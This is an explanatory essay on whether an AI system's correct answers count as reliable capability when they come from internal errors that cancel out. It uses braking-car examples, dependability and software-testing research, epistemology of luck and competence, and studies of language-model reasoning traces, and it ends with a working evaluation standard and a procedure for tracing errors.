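# Whether correct AI outputs produced by cancelling internal errors count as reliable capability

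## What it means for internal errors to cancel

An AI system usually produces its output from intermediate results, such as a distance estimate, a line of working, or a list of numbers inside a neural network. Errors in two of these results cancel when one undoes the effect of the other, so that the output is right and shows no sign of either error.

Two internal errors could cancel in a car with automatic braking. The depth estimator uses camera images to calculate the distance to the nearest obstacle, but its output is only 0.9 of the true distance. The braking module, which decides when to brake, was designed to use that output unchanged, but it wrongly multiplies it by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If an obstacle is 50 m ahead, the estimator outputs 45 m, the braking module converts this back to 50 m, and the car brakes at the right moment. The errors cancel at every distance, so every braking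 decision is correct as long as both factors stay the same. They would no longer cancel if a mechanic repaired only one module or if rain changed the estimator's readings.

### An error needs a reference

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (a standards body), defines *error* as a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct" one (2024). The true and specified values can differ. The estimator's 45 m is 5 m short of the true distance, and the braking module's 50 m matches it. But the braking module is specified to pass the number on unchanged, so it should have produced 45 m, and its output is 5 m too high. An auditor who compared every intermediate value with the truth would therefore find only the estimator's error. To find both, the auditor has to compare each module's output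 with what the module should have produced from the input it received.

An internal error is a difference between an intermediate result and what that result should be according to a stated reference. The reference may be a specification, the true value, or a reference model, which is another system whose intermediate results are used as the standard.

The choice of reference can even make the errors disappear. Suppose the designers had agreed that the estimator would report distances in units of 1.11 m and that the braking module would convert them back to metres. The modules would produce the same values, 45 and 50, but neither would be in error. A claim that two errors cancelled is therefore only as well supported as the specification, measurement or model used to identify them.

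### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service deviates from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or hypothesised cause of an error. In the car, the faults are a bad calibration constant in the estimator and a stray multiplication in the braking code. The errors are the wrong results these faults produce on a given trip. A failure would be braking too late or too early, which doesn't happen because the errors cancel.

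Faulty code can run without producing an error. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) discusses a program that should return the middle of three numbers, x, y and z. One line returns y where it should return x. Given 3, 3 and 5, the program runs the faulty line without error because x and y are both 3. Given 2, 1 and 3, it returns 1 instead of 2.

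Whether something counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Avižienis and colleagues define a component as failing as soon as an error reaches its own output, even if that error is still internal to the larger system. The depth estimator therefore fails at every reading, although the car does not. The estimator's failure is an external fault for the braking module. Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, calls the step from fault to error "activation", the step from error to failure "propagation", and the step from one component's failure to a fault in the next "causation".

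Many errors never cause a failure, and Avižienis and colleagues give two kinds of reason. The system may have redundancy, either built in as protection or present by accident, that stops the error from causing a failure. Or the system may never use the part of its state that is wrong, or may overwrite it in time. Their list doesn't separately include a second error that happens to offset the first, which should be added when judging AI answers.

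### Five fates of an internal error

For example, the correct answer to 6 × 7 + 8 is 50. An error in working it out can have any of the following outcomes.

| Fate | What happens to the error | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | It feeds the output, but another internal error offsets its effect | 6 × 7 = 41, then 41 + 8 = 50 | 50, correct |
| Corrected | A later step detects it and replaces it with the right result | 6 × 7 = 41, a check gives 42, then 42 + 8 = 50 | 50, correct |
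| Unused | The final output does not depend on it | 6 × 7 = 42, an aside puts 7 × 8 at 54, then 42 + 8 = 50 | 50, correct |
| Absorbed | It reaches the output stage but is too small, or of the wrong kind, to change the answer | 6 × 7 = 41, then 41 + 8 = 49, and the task asks for the nearest ten | 50, correct |
| Propagated | It makes the final output wrong | 6 × 7 = 41, then 41 + 8 = 49 | 49, wrong |

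Only the propagated error is visible in the final answer. The other four calculations end in 50, as does a calculation with no slip, so a reader who sees only the 50 cannot tell which calculation produced it. Yet they give quite different grounds for confidence. The check in the corrected calculation responds to the slip and could have caught a slip of another size. The cancelled calculation contains no check. Its addition happens to be one too high after a multiplication that was one too low, and with a correct multiplication it would have given 51.

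Whether an error affects the output can vary from run to run, because the same fault can give a correct result for one input and a wrong result for another. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives a short program in which a faulty line computes 3x instead of x + 2. A later line keeps only the remainder after division by 4. For an input of 5, the faulty line produces 15 instead of 7, but both numbers leave a remainder of 3, so the error disappears. For an input of 4, it produces 12 instead of 6. The remainders are 0 and 2, so the program returns the wrong number.

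Software testers call it coincidental correctness when a program executes a defect but still gives the right output. In the strong form, the defect also corrupts the program's state. Abou Assi and colleagues looked for the strong form among the tests that accompany 395 real defects in Java programs, and found 38.1 times as many such tests as failing ones. They warn that these passes make a program look more reliable than it is, since the hidden defect may surface after an unrelated change to the code. Their category includes any corrupted state that leaves the output right, whatever the reason. They attribute the effect to steps that lose information, as the remainder does above, so the figure probably reflects mostly absorbed errors and is weak evidence of how often errors cancel.

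Jahangirova and colleagues studied the same collection of defects and found practically no vanishing errors when they examined what a single method returned. When they looked only at the output of a whole program, the rate rose to 11.4%. The two studies count different things, but both found that more errors vanished when the test spanned more of the program. A user who sees only final outputs therefore sees the fewest errors.

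Cancellation in the strict sense requires at least two errors. *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017) estimates how likely it is when two faults interact. It models a program as one function feeding another, with a fault in each. When the first function produces a wrong value, the final output is right only if the second, faulty function turns that value into the right output. If the second function has m possible inputs and n possible outputs, it could be any of nᵐ functions, of which nᵐ⁻¹ give the right output for that value. If all of them are equally likely, the chance of cancellation is 1/n, which is one half for a yes-or-no output and one in a hundred for an output in whole metres from 1 to 100. In 25 real projects, Gopinath and colleagues found that tests that caught a fault by itself still caught it in combination with others more than 99% of the time.

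The 1/n figure assumes that the later function is equally likely to be any function of its type, and it is reassuring only as far as that assumption holds. If something in the way a system was built makes one error tend to offset another, the figure is wrong. *Effectively Sampling Higher Order Mutants Using Causal Effect* (2021), which studies deliberately planted faults, also points out that one fault can mask another only where the program connects their locations, and that masking becomes more likely the more often the connection is active. In the car, the connection is always active because the braking module receives every distance that the estimator reports.

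### Cancellation within a case and across cases

In the braking example, two wrong steps offset each other within one case and produce a right result. People also say that errors cancel when they offset each other across cases. Suppose a different car faces two obstacles, each 50 m away, and its final estimates are 45 m and 55 m. Its average signed error is zero, but it was wrong both times. Total scores can also hide offsetting changes. If an update makes a model fail ten questions it used to get right and get right ten it used to fail, its test score stays the same.

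Checking the answers one at a time reveals cancellation across cases. So does the average absolute error, which ignores direction and is 5 m for the two obstacles. Neither method reveals the cancellation in the original car. Its final figures, 50 m and 50 m, are both correct, so its absolute and signed errors are both zero. Finding cancellation within a case requires looking at the intermediate results.

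### Where the intermediate results are

A subsystem, such as the depth estimator, is a part of a larger system with its own input, output and function. Its makers have usually written down what it should do, and we can often measure the true value too, so the reference for judging its errors is seldom in doubt.

A layer is one stage of a neural network. It combines a list of numbers using weights set by training, then passes a new list to the next layer. A large language model has dozens of layers. Nobody specifies what the intermediate lists should contain, so researchers have to identify errors by comparing them with a reference, such as another network or an undisturbed run of the same one. Networks can learn to correct errors in these intermediate values. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a model whose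 trainers randomly corrupted parts of its internal state, so that it could do well only by detecting wrong values and correcting them before continuing.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, consists of the intermediate steps that a language model writes before its final answer. These steps are judged against ordinary mathematics, physics or logic. Traces can be long. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) counted an average of about 456 steps per competition mathematics problem for one model. Traces can also show a model correcting its own errors. In a chemistry trace that Lee and colleagues reproduce, the model gives the mass of a group of atoms as 31, writes "Wait", recalculates and gets 45, which is right.

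Other outcomes for an error are harder to identify from the written trace. Lee and colleagues sort errors in traces into three groups: unused, neglected (a premise of a correct answer) and faithful (a premise of a wrong one). The neglected group includes both cancelled and absorbed errors. Lee and colleagues also assign errors to these groups by how the steps connect in the text, but when they measured how strongly each step influenced later ones inside a model, the results did not match those connections. A step may therefore have had an effect even if it looks unused in the text, or none even if it looks essential.

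Earlier work also uses one term, "restoration error", for both cancelled and silently corrected errors, which can look identical in a trace. *Faith and Fate* (2023), a study of multi-step problems such as long multiplication, uses it for a step that has the right value but comes from a wrong computation. The braking module's 50 m fits that description. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) uses it for a model silently correcting its own earlier mistake, and reports finding such cases only where the model had probably seen the question in training.

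For this reason, counts of right answers with wrong steps give only an upper limit on visible cancellation. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, collected 237 solutions that three leading models wrote to 79 hard physics questions. Of these, 130 were correct and free of error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the correct answer with an error in the reasoning. So about 16% of the correct solutions contained a mistake. Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false step in each solution but deliberately did not judge how much the answer depended on it, so the data don't show which of the 24 errors cancelled, if any. *Faith and Fate*, an older paper, reports a much higher figure with the same limitation. In its results, 82.3% of correct products of a four-digit and a two-digit number came with at least one error in the intermediate steps. The paper takes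 this as a sign of memorisation, and if the answers were memorised, they did not depend on the steps containing the errors.

Suppose someone has watched the car brake correctly a thousand times without observing either module. That record is consistent with a car that has no errors, and with one whose errors cancelled, were harmless or were corrected every time. Avižienis and colleagues define a dependable system as one that delivers service that can "justifiably be trusted" or, alternatively, as one whose failures are no more frequent or severe than is acceptable. A thousand correct stops are evidence about how often the car fails, but much weaker evidence about why it doesn't. The practical question is whether a person with only that record may rely on the next stop.

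## What a correct answer must show to count as reliable capability

Whether a thousand correct stops justify relying on the next one depends on which of three main standards we apply. The success-rate standard requires only that a system get the right result often enough across its operating range, meaning the inputs, conditions and component versions for which someone claims the capability. The competence standard also requires the success to come from the system's skill at the task. The robustness standard requires the system to be able to succeed even if circumstances change slightly.

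The arguments for and against these standards come mostly from epistemology, which asks what a true belief needs, besides being true, to count as knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* describes an agreement going back to Plato that a belief which is true by luck isn't knowledge. Evaluators ask about a capability, which covers many cases, whereas knowledge concerns one belief at a time, so some of the philosophers' arguments prove less about capability than they first seem to.

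### Three cars to judge

Three versions of the braking car example make the standards easier to compare. In each, a depth estimator outputs an estimated distance to an obstacle, and a braking module uses that estimate to control the brakes.

In the lucky car, the estimator and the braking module make unrelated errors. On each reading, each error is a whole number of metres between −5 and +5, with every value equally likely. Once, the estimator was 5 m short, the braking module added 5 m, and the car braked correctly. Of the 121 possible pairs of errors, 11 add up to zero, so the car gets the distance right about 9% of the time.

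The fixed-offset car is the original one. Its estimator always outputs 0.9 of the true distance, and its braking module always multiplies by 1/0.9.

The self-adjusting car has the same estimator, plus a radar that detects only large metal objects. Whenever the camera and radar detect the same vehicle, the braking module compares the two distances, calculates the estimator's current factor and divides later readings by it. If rain lowers the factor from 0.9 to 0.8, the module starts dividing by 0.8, so the car corrects the estimator's error instead of cancelling it.

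### Counting successes

Epistemologists call the success-rate standard process reliabilism. Conee and Feldman (1998), who reject the theory, state its central idea in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* as the claim that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Alvin Goldman, who pioneered the theory, pointed out that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning usually don't. He took this difference to explain why the latter produce justified beliefs. Conee and Feldman borrow William Alston's definition of reliability, under which a type of process is reliable if most of the beliefs it would produce, across the many kinds of situation that people ordinarily meet, are true.

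*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines capability in a similar way. It studies a training method that rewards a language model when an automatic check accepts its answer, and defines the model's capability on a problem by the probability that one sampled solution has the right final answer. If the probability is at least 0.125, the problem is in the model's "feasible set". If it is below about 0.023, the problem is in the "null set", and anything between is transitional. The upper threshold is 1/8, so eight attempts at a feasible problem contain at least one success on average. The lower threshold comes from applying the rule of three to 128 failed attempts. Under this statistical rule of thumb, if an event never happens in n independent trials, its probability is probably below 3/n.

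The 0.125 threshold is meant to separate stable capability from lucky guesses, but it is low. A model exactly at the threshold has only a 66% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right. Random guessing on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 0.25 probability of success, which is above the threshold. The paper's tests required an exact answer to an algebra problem, where guessing would seldom work. The lucky car, at 9%, would be classed as transitional, but if its modules' errors never exceeded 3 m, it would be right one time in seven and would count as capable. A low threshold may suit a user who can sample eight solutions and check them all, but a car has only one attempt at each stop.

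Wang and colleagues' definition also doesn't quite match their explanation of why models fail at long problems. They grade only the final answer, so a solution with two cancelling errors counts as a success, but their explanation assumes that every step must be right. If each of five steps succeeds with probability 0.3, the whole chain's probability is 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises each step to 0.7, the chain's probability rises to about 0.168 and the problem becomes feasible. This product leaves out chains that succeed because their errors cancel. In their experiments, the correlation between the product of the step probabilities and success on whole problems ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. The assumption is therefore a fairly good guide for those tasks, although a correlation can't exclude some successes through wrong steps.

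The success-rate standard rejects the lucky car for any serious purpose and accepts the other two. It also rates the fixed-offset car the same as a car with no internal errors. If a car will only ever drive under the conditions in which its success rate was measured, that rate determines how often it will crash, and the internal route makes no further difference. By the rule of three, if the thousand correct stops were independent, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, whatever is going on inside. But this holds only if the next stop comes from the same mix of conditions as the first thousand, so a thousand stops on dry roads are no evidence about stopping in rain.

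Counting only successes also discards evidence. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined records of models working on benchmarks whose scores no longer separate good models from better ones. The records still contained signals about capability, which in some domains were in the models' reasoning and tool use. A supporter of the success-rate standard can accept this finding, since how a model reaches its answers can help predict future success even if only success counts.

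### Success through competence

The philosopher Ernest Sosa has done the most to develop the competence standard. He assesses attempts of all kinds, including beliefs, by whether they are accurate, adroit and apt. An attempt is accurate if it succeeds and adroit if it manifests competence. He says in the 3:16 AM interview *the virtue epistemologist* that an attempt is apt if and only if "its success manifests the agent's pertinent ...".

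An attempt can be accurate and adroit without being apt. Sosa describes an archer who shoots skilfully at a target, in an example retold in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of his book *Epistemic Explanations*. An unexpected wind blows the arrow off course, then another blows it back, and it hits. The shot is accurate because it hit, and adroit because the archer shot well, but it isn't apt because the archer's skill does not explain why the arrow hit.

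Sosa's example shows that an evaluator can't establish competent success by checking separately that the result is right and that the system is skilled, because both can be true while the success has another cause. The winds in the example are unexpected and happen to match once, so it doesn't show that offsetting disturbances always rule out competence. If the same two gusts followed every shot on a certain range, the archer would hit every time, and we couldn't tell from the original example whether to credit her skill.

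Linda Zagzebski found a similar structure in Gettier cases, named after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. In one case, Smith shows you a new Ford and a bill of sale, so you believe that he owns a Ford. You infer that either Smith owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although you have no idea where Brown is. Smith was lying, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so what you inferred is true. In *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, Zagzebski (1994) describes this as an accident of good luck cancelling out an accident of bad luck.

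Zagzebski turned this into a recipe for counterexamples to almost any theory on which knowledge is true belief plus some extra ingredient. The recipe starts with a belief that has the extra ingredient but is false, which must be possible unless the ingredient guarantees truth. It then adds a second, independent accident that makes the belief true. For example, Mary has good eyesight and usually recognises her husband in his chair, even in dim light. One evening she mistakes his brother for him and believes that her husband is in the living room. Her husband is in the room, but on the other side, where she hasn't seen him. Her belief is true and as well grounded as on any other evening, but it isn't knowledge. *Gettier Cases and Gettier-Style Epistemic Luck* (2015) argues that the recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing Gettier cases. Even if that is right, particular cases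 such as Mary's can still involve double luck.

Zagzebski's argument shows evaluators that a success rate below 100%, however high, doesn't guarantee that any particular success came about in the usual way. A system that is right 99.9% of the time can still reach a correct answer by making two errors that cancel out.

But her argument doesn't cover the fixed-offset car. The recipe requires an initial failure whose cause can't be described systematically, and an estimator that outputs 0.9 of the distance on every reading fails in a highly systematic way. Zagzebski also distinguishes knowledge, which requires reaching the truth by the right path in each case, from justification, which only requires a path that usually gets there. A claim about capability is closer to one about justification, because it concerns what usually happens. One answer that was right through double luck is no evidence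 of a capability, but it doesn't prove that the system lacks one.

The lucky car therefore clearly fails the competence standard, and the self-adjusting car passes because it succeeds by measuring the estimator's error and allowing for it. Whether the fixed-offset car passes depends on where the competence has to be. If a whole car can be competent, this one is, since it dependably turns camera images into correct distances. If a system's competence has to come from parts that each do their own job correctly, it isn't. Sosa's three terms don't settle this. A reviewer of *Knowing Full Well*, another of Sosa's books, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews agreed with much of his approach but complained of not seeing what these attributes "really are", a problem that matters in practice when judging the fixed-offset car.

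### Surviving nearby changes

Other philosophers have tried to exclude luck directly. Pritchard, in *Anti-Luck Epistemology and the Gettier Problem*, treats the Gettier problem as a search for the condition on knowledge that keeps luck out. Two widely discussed candidates are safety and sensitivity. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, and sensitive if the person wouldn't have held it had it been false. In a well-known example, which Zagzebski also discusses, a region has three barn facades for every real barn. A driver there looks at a real barn and believes that it is one. His eyesight is good and his belief is true, but it isn't safe, because he would probably have been wrong if he had looked at a different "barn".

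The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply a related idea to AI models. They describe a man who reliably tells Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised these particular vases, or he may be sorting them by condition in a collection where the forgeries happen to be in the worst condition. In either case he would score well without a general ability to detect forgeries. They also cite BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others, largely by using simple rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which those rules fail.

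Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability includes a condition to rule out such coincidences. On their definition, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a particular phrasing of the prompt, it reliably succeeds when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They informally call producing such output "trying", without claiming that models have intentions.

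One proposed test for reliable capability is to change the input. The output should change when the task changes, and stay the same when only irrelevant details do. Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to always output 57 would still answer 57 after the numbers changed. A model instructed to output a random number between 50 and 60 would probably give a different answer when only the wording changed.

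The fixed-offset car passes this test because its distance figure changes when the obstacle moves and stays the same when someone repaints the obstacle. Harding and Sharadin consider only changes that the system could meet in deployment, and they accept in a note that a person whose heuristic gives the right answer on all vases can detect forgeries. Their analysis therefore rules out a system that is really doing a different task, such as repeating a number, but not one with an odd internal route that always works. They acknowledge that a purely behavioural test can't distinguish two capabilities that always produce the same behaviour, and that evaluators may sometimes have to look inside the model.

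A stricter version of the robustness standard would also test the system with changed parts. If a mechanic fitted a perfect estimator, the fixed-offset car would treat an obstacle 50 m away as 55.6 m away and brake too late. The self-adjusting car, after comparing camera and radar, would measure the estimator's factor as 1 and continue to use 50 m. In rain, with the estimator's factor at 0.8, the fixed-offset car would treat the same obstacle as 44.4 m away and brake too early.

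A robustness test has to check whether answers stay correct, not just whether they stay the same. Zagzebski gives the example of a physician, Dr Jones, whose patient has all the symptoms of virus X and very high antibody levels. Dr Jones diagnoses virus X, and would have done so in many slightly different circumstances. But an unknown virus caused the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection. The diagnosis is true only because the patient also happens to have caught virus X, too recently for it to show. The patient could easily not have caught it, and Dr Jones would then have made the same diagnosis and been wrong. Similarly, a model may give the same answer to twenty rewordings of a question and still be right by luck.

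### Where the verdicts differ

| | Success rate | Competence | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky car | Fails: right about 9% of the time | Fails: skill does not explain the success | Fails: about ten readings in eleven go wrong |
| Fixed-offset car | Passes within its range | Disputed: passes if the whole car can have the competence, fails if every part must do its own job | Passes when the input changes, fails when only one module changes |
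| Self-adjusting car | Passes where the radar works | Passes | Passes in both cases, as long as the radar is accurate and its last comparison is recent |

The standards disagree only about the fixed-offset car, and much of the disagreement between the success-rate and robustness standards is about the operating range. If the range includes rain or a replacement estimator, the car's success rate over that range falls and the car fails both standards. If the range excludes them, a supporter of robustness has to explain why a change that nobody claims the car can handle should count against it. The best explanation is that people replace parts and misjudge conditions, but that is an argument for claiming a wider range.

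Someone who holds the strict competence standard would reject the fixed-offset car even if its range covered everything it would ever meet, because the standard requires every part to do its own job. Epistemologists have a similar disagreement about knowledge. *Stratified Virtue Epistemology* defends the view that knowledge is truth through ability, and claims that this view does better than accounts based on safety.

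### Whether a matched part is in error at all

One objection is that the fixed-offset car doesn't contain any errors. As the example of distances in units of 1.11 m showed, the same two modules would be free of error if their designers had agreed on the conversion. The objector concludes that a standard penalising cancelling errors in fact penalises a choice of documentation.

Harding and Sharadin's paper offers some support for this. They have to decide what counts as part of a model, for example whether to include the software that splits text into pieces before the model processes it. Their principle is that it makes sense to treat something as part of the model if evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation. By the same reasoning, if nobody tests or uses the estimator without this braking module, it is natural to evaluate the two together. The figure that passes between them is then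 an internal signal that needn't be in ordinary metres.

The objection is partly right, because calling an intermediate value an error doesn't by itself show that the system is unreliable. This matters most inside neural networks, whose intermediate values usually have no specification.

But a new specification doesn't change what the car does. With a perfect estimator, it would still treat 50 m as 55.6 m, whether we call this an uncancelled error or a mismatch of units. A new specification can't make the lucky car's figures right either, because its errors change unpredictably from one reading to the next and no fixed conversion between the modules would correct them. And if evaluators could write the specification afterwards to fit whatever the parts did, every system would be free of error by definition.

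If engineers specify in advance that the estimator must output 0.9 of the true distance, a mechanic who replaces it can check the new one against that requirement. Without the specification, the braking module still depends on the 0.9, but the mechanic has no warning. It is therefore more useful for the evaluator to find out what keeps the two values matched than to decide whether the offset is "really" an error. The match could come from a documented requirement, training that fitted one part to the other, or a mathematical proof.

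### How the description changes the reliability figure

Conee and Feldman's objection to reliabilism, the generality problem, concerns which success rate to use. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple nearby. The exact sequence of events in her eyes and brain happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process can have one, and her process belongs to many types. Forming beliefs by sight is fairly reliable. Judging that a maple is near from a characteristic view of maple leaves is much more reliable. Identifying the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction is generally unreliable, but Smith is doing that too, because the window pane is a solid, transparent obstruction. Reliabilists have to say which type determines whether her belief is justified.

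Conee and Feldman set three requirements for an answer. It must follow a principle instead of choosing a type case by case, give plausible verdicts, and not secretly rely on another theory of justification. They compare a theory without such a principle to the claim that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, where we learn which type is suitable by seeing which horse won. They consider everyday categories, scientific categories and the context in which someone makes the judgement, and conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

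The same problem arises for the fixed-offset car. Suppose it brakes correctly at every stop in dry weather and at none in rain, and that one stop in ten happens in rain. Its success rate is 100% for dry stops, 0% for rainy stops and 90% overall. All three figures are correct, and both the 0% and the 90% rates apply to the next stop in rain.

Reliabilists need a general rule that selects the right type for every belief. An evaluator can avoid part of this problem by making a more limited claim and stating its range, such as "this car brakes correctly at 99.9% of stops on dry roads, with these versions of both modules". *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) takes a similar approach with language models. It groups test questions that share structured conditions and defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over one or more such groups, not as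 a single benchmark score. It also warns against treating one failure as proof of a weakness, since the cause may be ambiguous wording or an error in reading the answer. By the same reasoning, one success should not be treated as proof of a capability.

Stating a range works only if the evaluator does so before seeing the results. Someone who tests the car in all weathers, sees it fail in rain and then claims success "on dry roads" has chosen the range to fit the results. The failures may be a good reason to propose a narrower range, but the car then needs a new test. The user also has to know whether the next case is inside the range, which can be difficult if that depends on something nobody monitors, such as a slight change in camera calibration.

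Both of the other standards face a problem similar to the generality problem, so it isn't a reason to prefer either of them. An archer may be competent in still air but not in wind, so a judgement about her competence also depends on how we describe the conditions. Robustness depends on which changes count as nearby. The philosopher Michael Bishop argues that every theory of justification needs a solution to the generality problem. Conee replies in *The specificity of the generality problem* that one form of the problem is specific to process reliabilism. Even if Conee is right about theories of justification, an evaluator has to state the range of a capability under any of the three standards.

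### A working standard

An evaluator may count correct answers that depend on cancelling errors as evidence of reliable capability when all of the following hold:

1. Before testing, the evaluator stated the task, the required success rate and the operating range, including the versions of the components.
2. The system reached that rate on new cases drawn from the whole of that range.
3. The evaluator can identify what keeps the errors matched, and has evidence that it holds across the range.
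4. Nobody has since changed a component or moved the system outside the range without testing it again.

The lucky car does not count as reliable, because its success rate is low and nothing keeps its errors matched. The fixed-offset car can count as reliable on dry roads with its present modules, because two constants that an engineer can read keep its errors matched. That claim no longer holds once a mechanic replaces the estimator. The self-adjusting car can count as reliable in a wider range of conditions, including rain, if tests in rain confirm it.

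The third condition is needed because no test covers every case. If an evaluator could test the car at every stop it would ever make, the success rate alone would be enough. In practice, the evaluator has to judge whether the untested cases are like the tested ones, and knowing why the errors match is some of the best evidence available. Under the working standard, a system with a high success rate that no one can explain may be capable, but an evaluator cannot yet claim that it is.

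Supporters of the success-rate standard can accept this, since the route counts only as evidence about the rate. Supporters of robustness can accept it too, although they will often want a wider range. Supporters of the strict competence standard would reject it for giving the fixed-offset car credit for answers that are right only because two parts each fail at their own job. In their view, an archer whose arrows reach the target thanks to two dependable gusts of wind has not shown that she can hit it. Someone who thinks the whole car can have a competence would not have this objection.

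## Checking the written reasoning behind correct answers

An evaluator has to find two errors before finding out what keeps them matched. In a language model, the easiest place to look is the reasoning trace, because anyone who knows the subject can read it and spot a wrong step. But finding a wrong step doesn't establish that errors cancelled. The answer may not have depended on that step, or the model may have corrected it later.

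### Following each error to the answer

An evaluator can sort the errors in a trace as follows:

1. Split the trace into steps, each of which makes one claim or does one calculation.
2. Record which earlier steps, and which facts from the question, each step uses.
3. Judge whether each step follows from what it uses.
4. Start at the final answer and follow the links backwards, marking every step that the answer depends on.
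5. Assign each error one of the five fates: cancelled, corrected, unused, absorbed or propagated.

Suppose a school buys 12 boxes of 24 pencils, keeps 38 pencils in reserve and divides the rest equally among 5 classes. Each class gets 50 pencils, because 12 × 24 = 288, 288 − 38 = 250 and 250 ÷ 5 = 50. A model also answers 50, but writes this:

| Step | Written working | Uses | Valid? | Fate of the error |
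|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 × 24 = 278 | The question | No, it should be 288 | Cancelled, with step 3 |
| 2 | 24 pencils is three dozen | The question | No, it is two dozen | Unused |
| 3 | 278 − 28 = 250 | Step 1 and the question | No, the reserve is 38, so it should be 240 | Cancelled, with step 1 |
| 4 | 250 ÷ 5 = 45 | Step 3 and the question | No, it should be 50 | Corrected in step 5 |
| 5 | Wait, 5 × 45 is only 225, so it is 50 | Steps 3 and 4 | Yes | |
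| 6 | Each class gets 50 pencils | Step 5 | Yes | |

Tracing back from step 6 leads to step 5, which replaces the result of step 4, and then to steps 3 and 1. It does not lead to step 2.

To confirm that the errors in steps 1 and 3 cancel, the evaluator can repair them one at a time on paper. Repairing only step 1 gives 288 − 28 = 260, or 52 pencils per class. Repairing only step 3 gives 278 − 38 = 240, or 48 per class. Both answers are wrong, and repairing both steps gives 50 again. Repairing an absorbed error, by contrast, does not change the answer. If the model had made only the error in step 1 and the question had asked whether each class gets about 20, 50 or 80 pencils, it would have calculated 48 and still chosen 50.

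The result of step 3 resembles the braking module's 50 m. It is correct, because 250 pencils are left after the school sets aside its reserve, but it doesn't follow from what the step used.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives a shorter example. Asked for 15% of 80, a model multiplies 80 by 0.2 and writes that the result is 12. Advani points out that it should have used 0.15. But 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the model reached the right answer only because it also multiplied wrongly. A record of only the first false step, such as the one Yeadon and colleagues kept for physics solutions, would omit this second error.

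Some invalid steps fit none of the five fates because they contain no wrong result. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to a university competition problem that asked for every positive integer n such that 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. The model tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, and correctly answered that only n = 1 works. The model hadn't proved this claim, but the claim is true, so there was no wrong value for another error to cancel. Studies that count invalid steps behind correct answers usually include such unproved claims, which is one reason their totals overstate cancellation.

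### How often wrong steps reach the answer

Lee and colleagues automated most of this procedure in ReasoningFlow, the annotation scheme behind their three groups of errors. Four of them first annotated 31 traces by hand, with two people working separately on each trace, and their labels agreed closely. They then used Gemini models to annotate 1,260 traces that five language models had written in response to competition mathematics problems (AIME), advanced science questions (GPQA) and debate topics. The annotation turns each trace into a graph whose arrows run from each step to the later steps that use it. For the mathematics and science traces, another Gemini model judged whether each reasoning step was valid. Its input included the question and the steps up to two links back in the graph, instead of the whole trace.

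Lee and colleagues traced the errors of three of the models, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B, all trained to reason at length before answering. On the mathematics and science questions, 79.6% of wrong steps had no connection to a final answer, 6.0% were premises of a correct answer and 14.4% led to a wrong one. These percentages are averages over six combinations of model and question set, weighted equally even though one contained 61 errors and another 3,398. Pooling all 8,134 errors gives 82.8%, 6.0% and 11.2%. Of the 1,403 errors connected to a final answer, 489 (about 35%) were connected to a correct one.

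The 6.0% is the "neglected" group, which includes absorbed errors, leaps to true conclusions and any cancelled errors. Even if all 489 were cancelled errors, they would form at most 244 cancelling pairs.

Some of the 489 may not be errors. When Lee and colleagues checked 153 steps that the judge had marked as wrong, they found 94 clear errors, 29 partial errors and 30 steps with no error. A false alarm in a sound solution looks the same as a harmless error, so false alarms at this rate, about a fifth of flags, could in principle account for the whole 6.0%.

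Missed connections can also make the 6.0% figure too low. Lee and colleagues reread 30 of the errors classed as unused and found that the annotation had missed a connection in three of them. If the same proportion held for all the unused errors, about 8% of all errors would leave that group, which is more than the 6.0%, and some of them might belong behind correct answers. The 6.0% is therefore an upper limit on cancellation only among the connections that the annotation found. When GPT-5.1 replaced Gemini as the annotator of DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, the share of errors behind correct answers rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, while the unused share stayed at almost 90%. The finding that most errors go unused is therefore much better supported than any estimate of how many were harmless premises.

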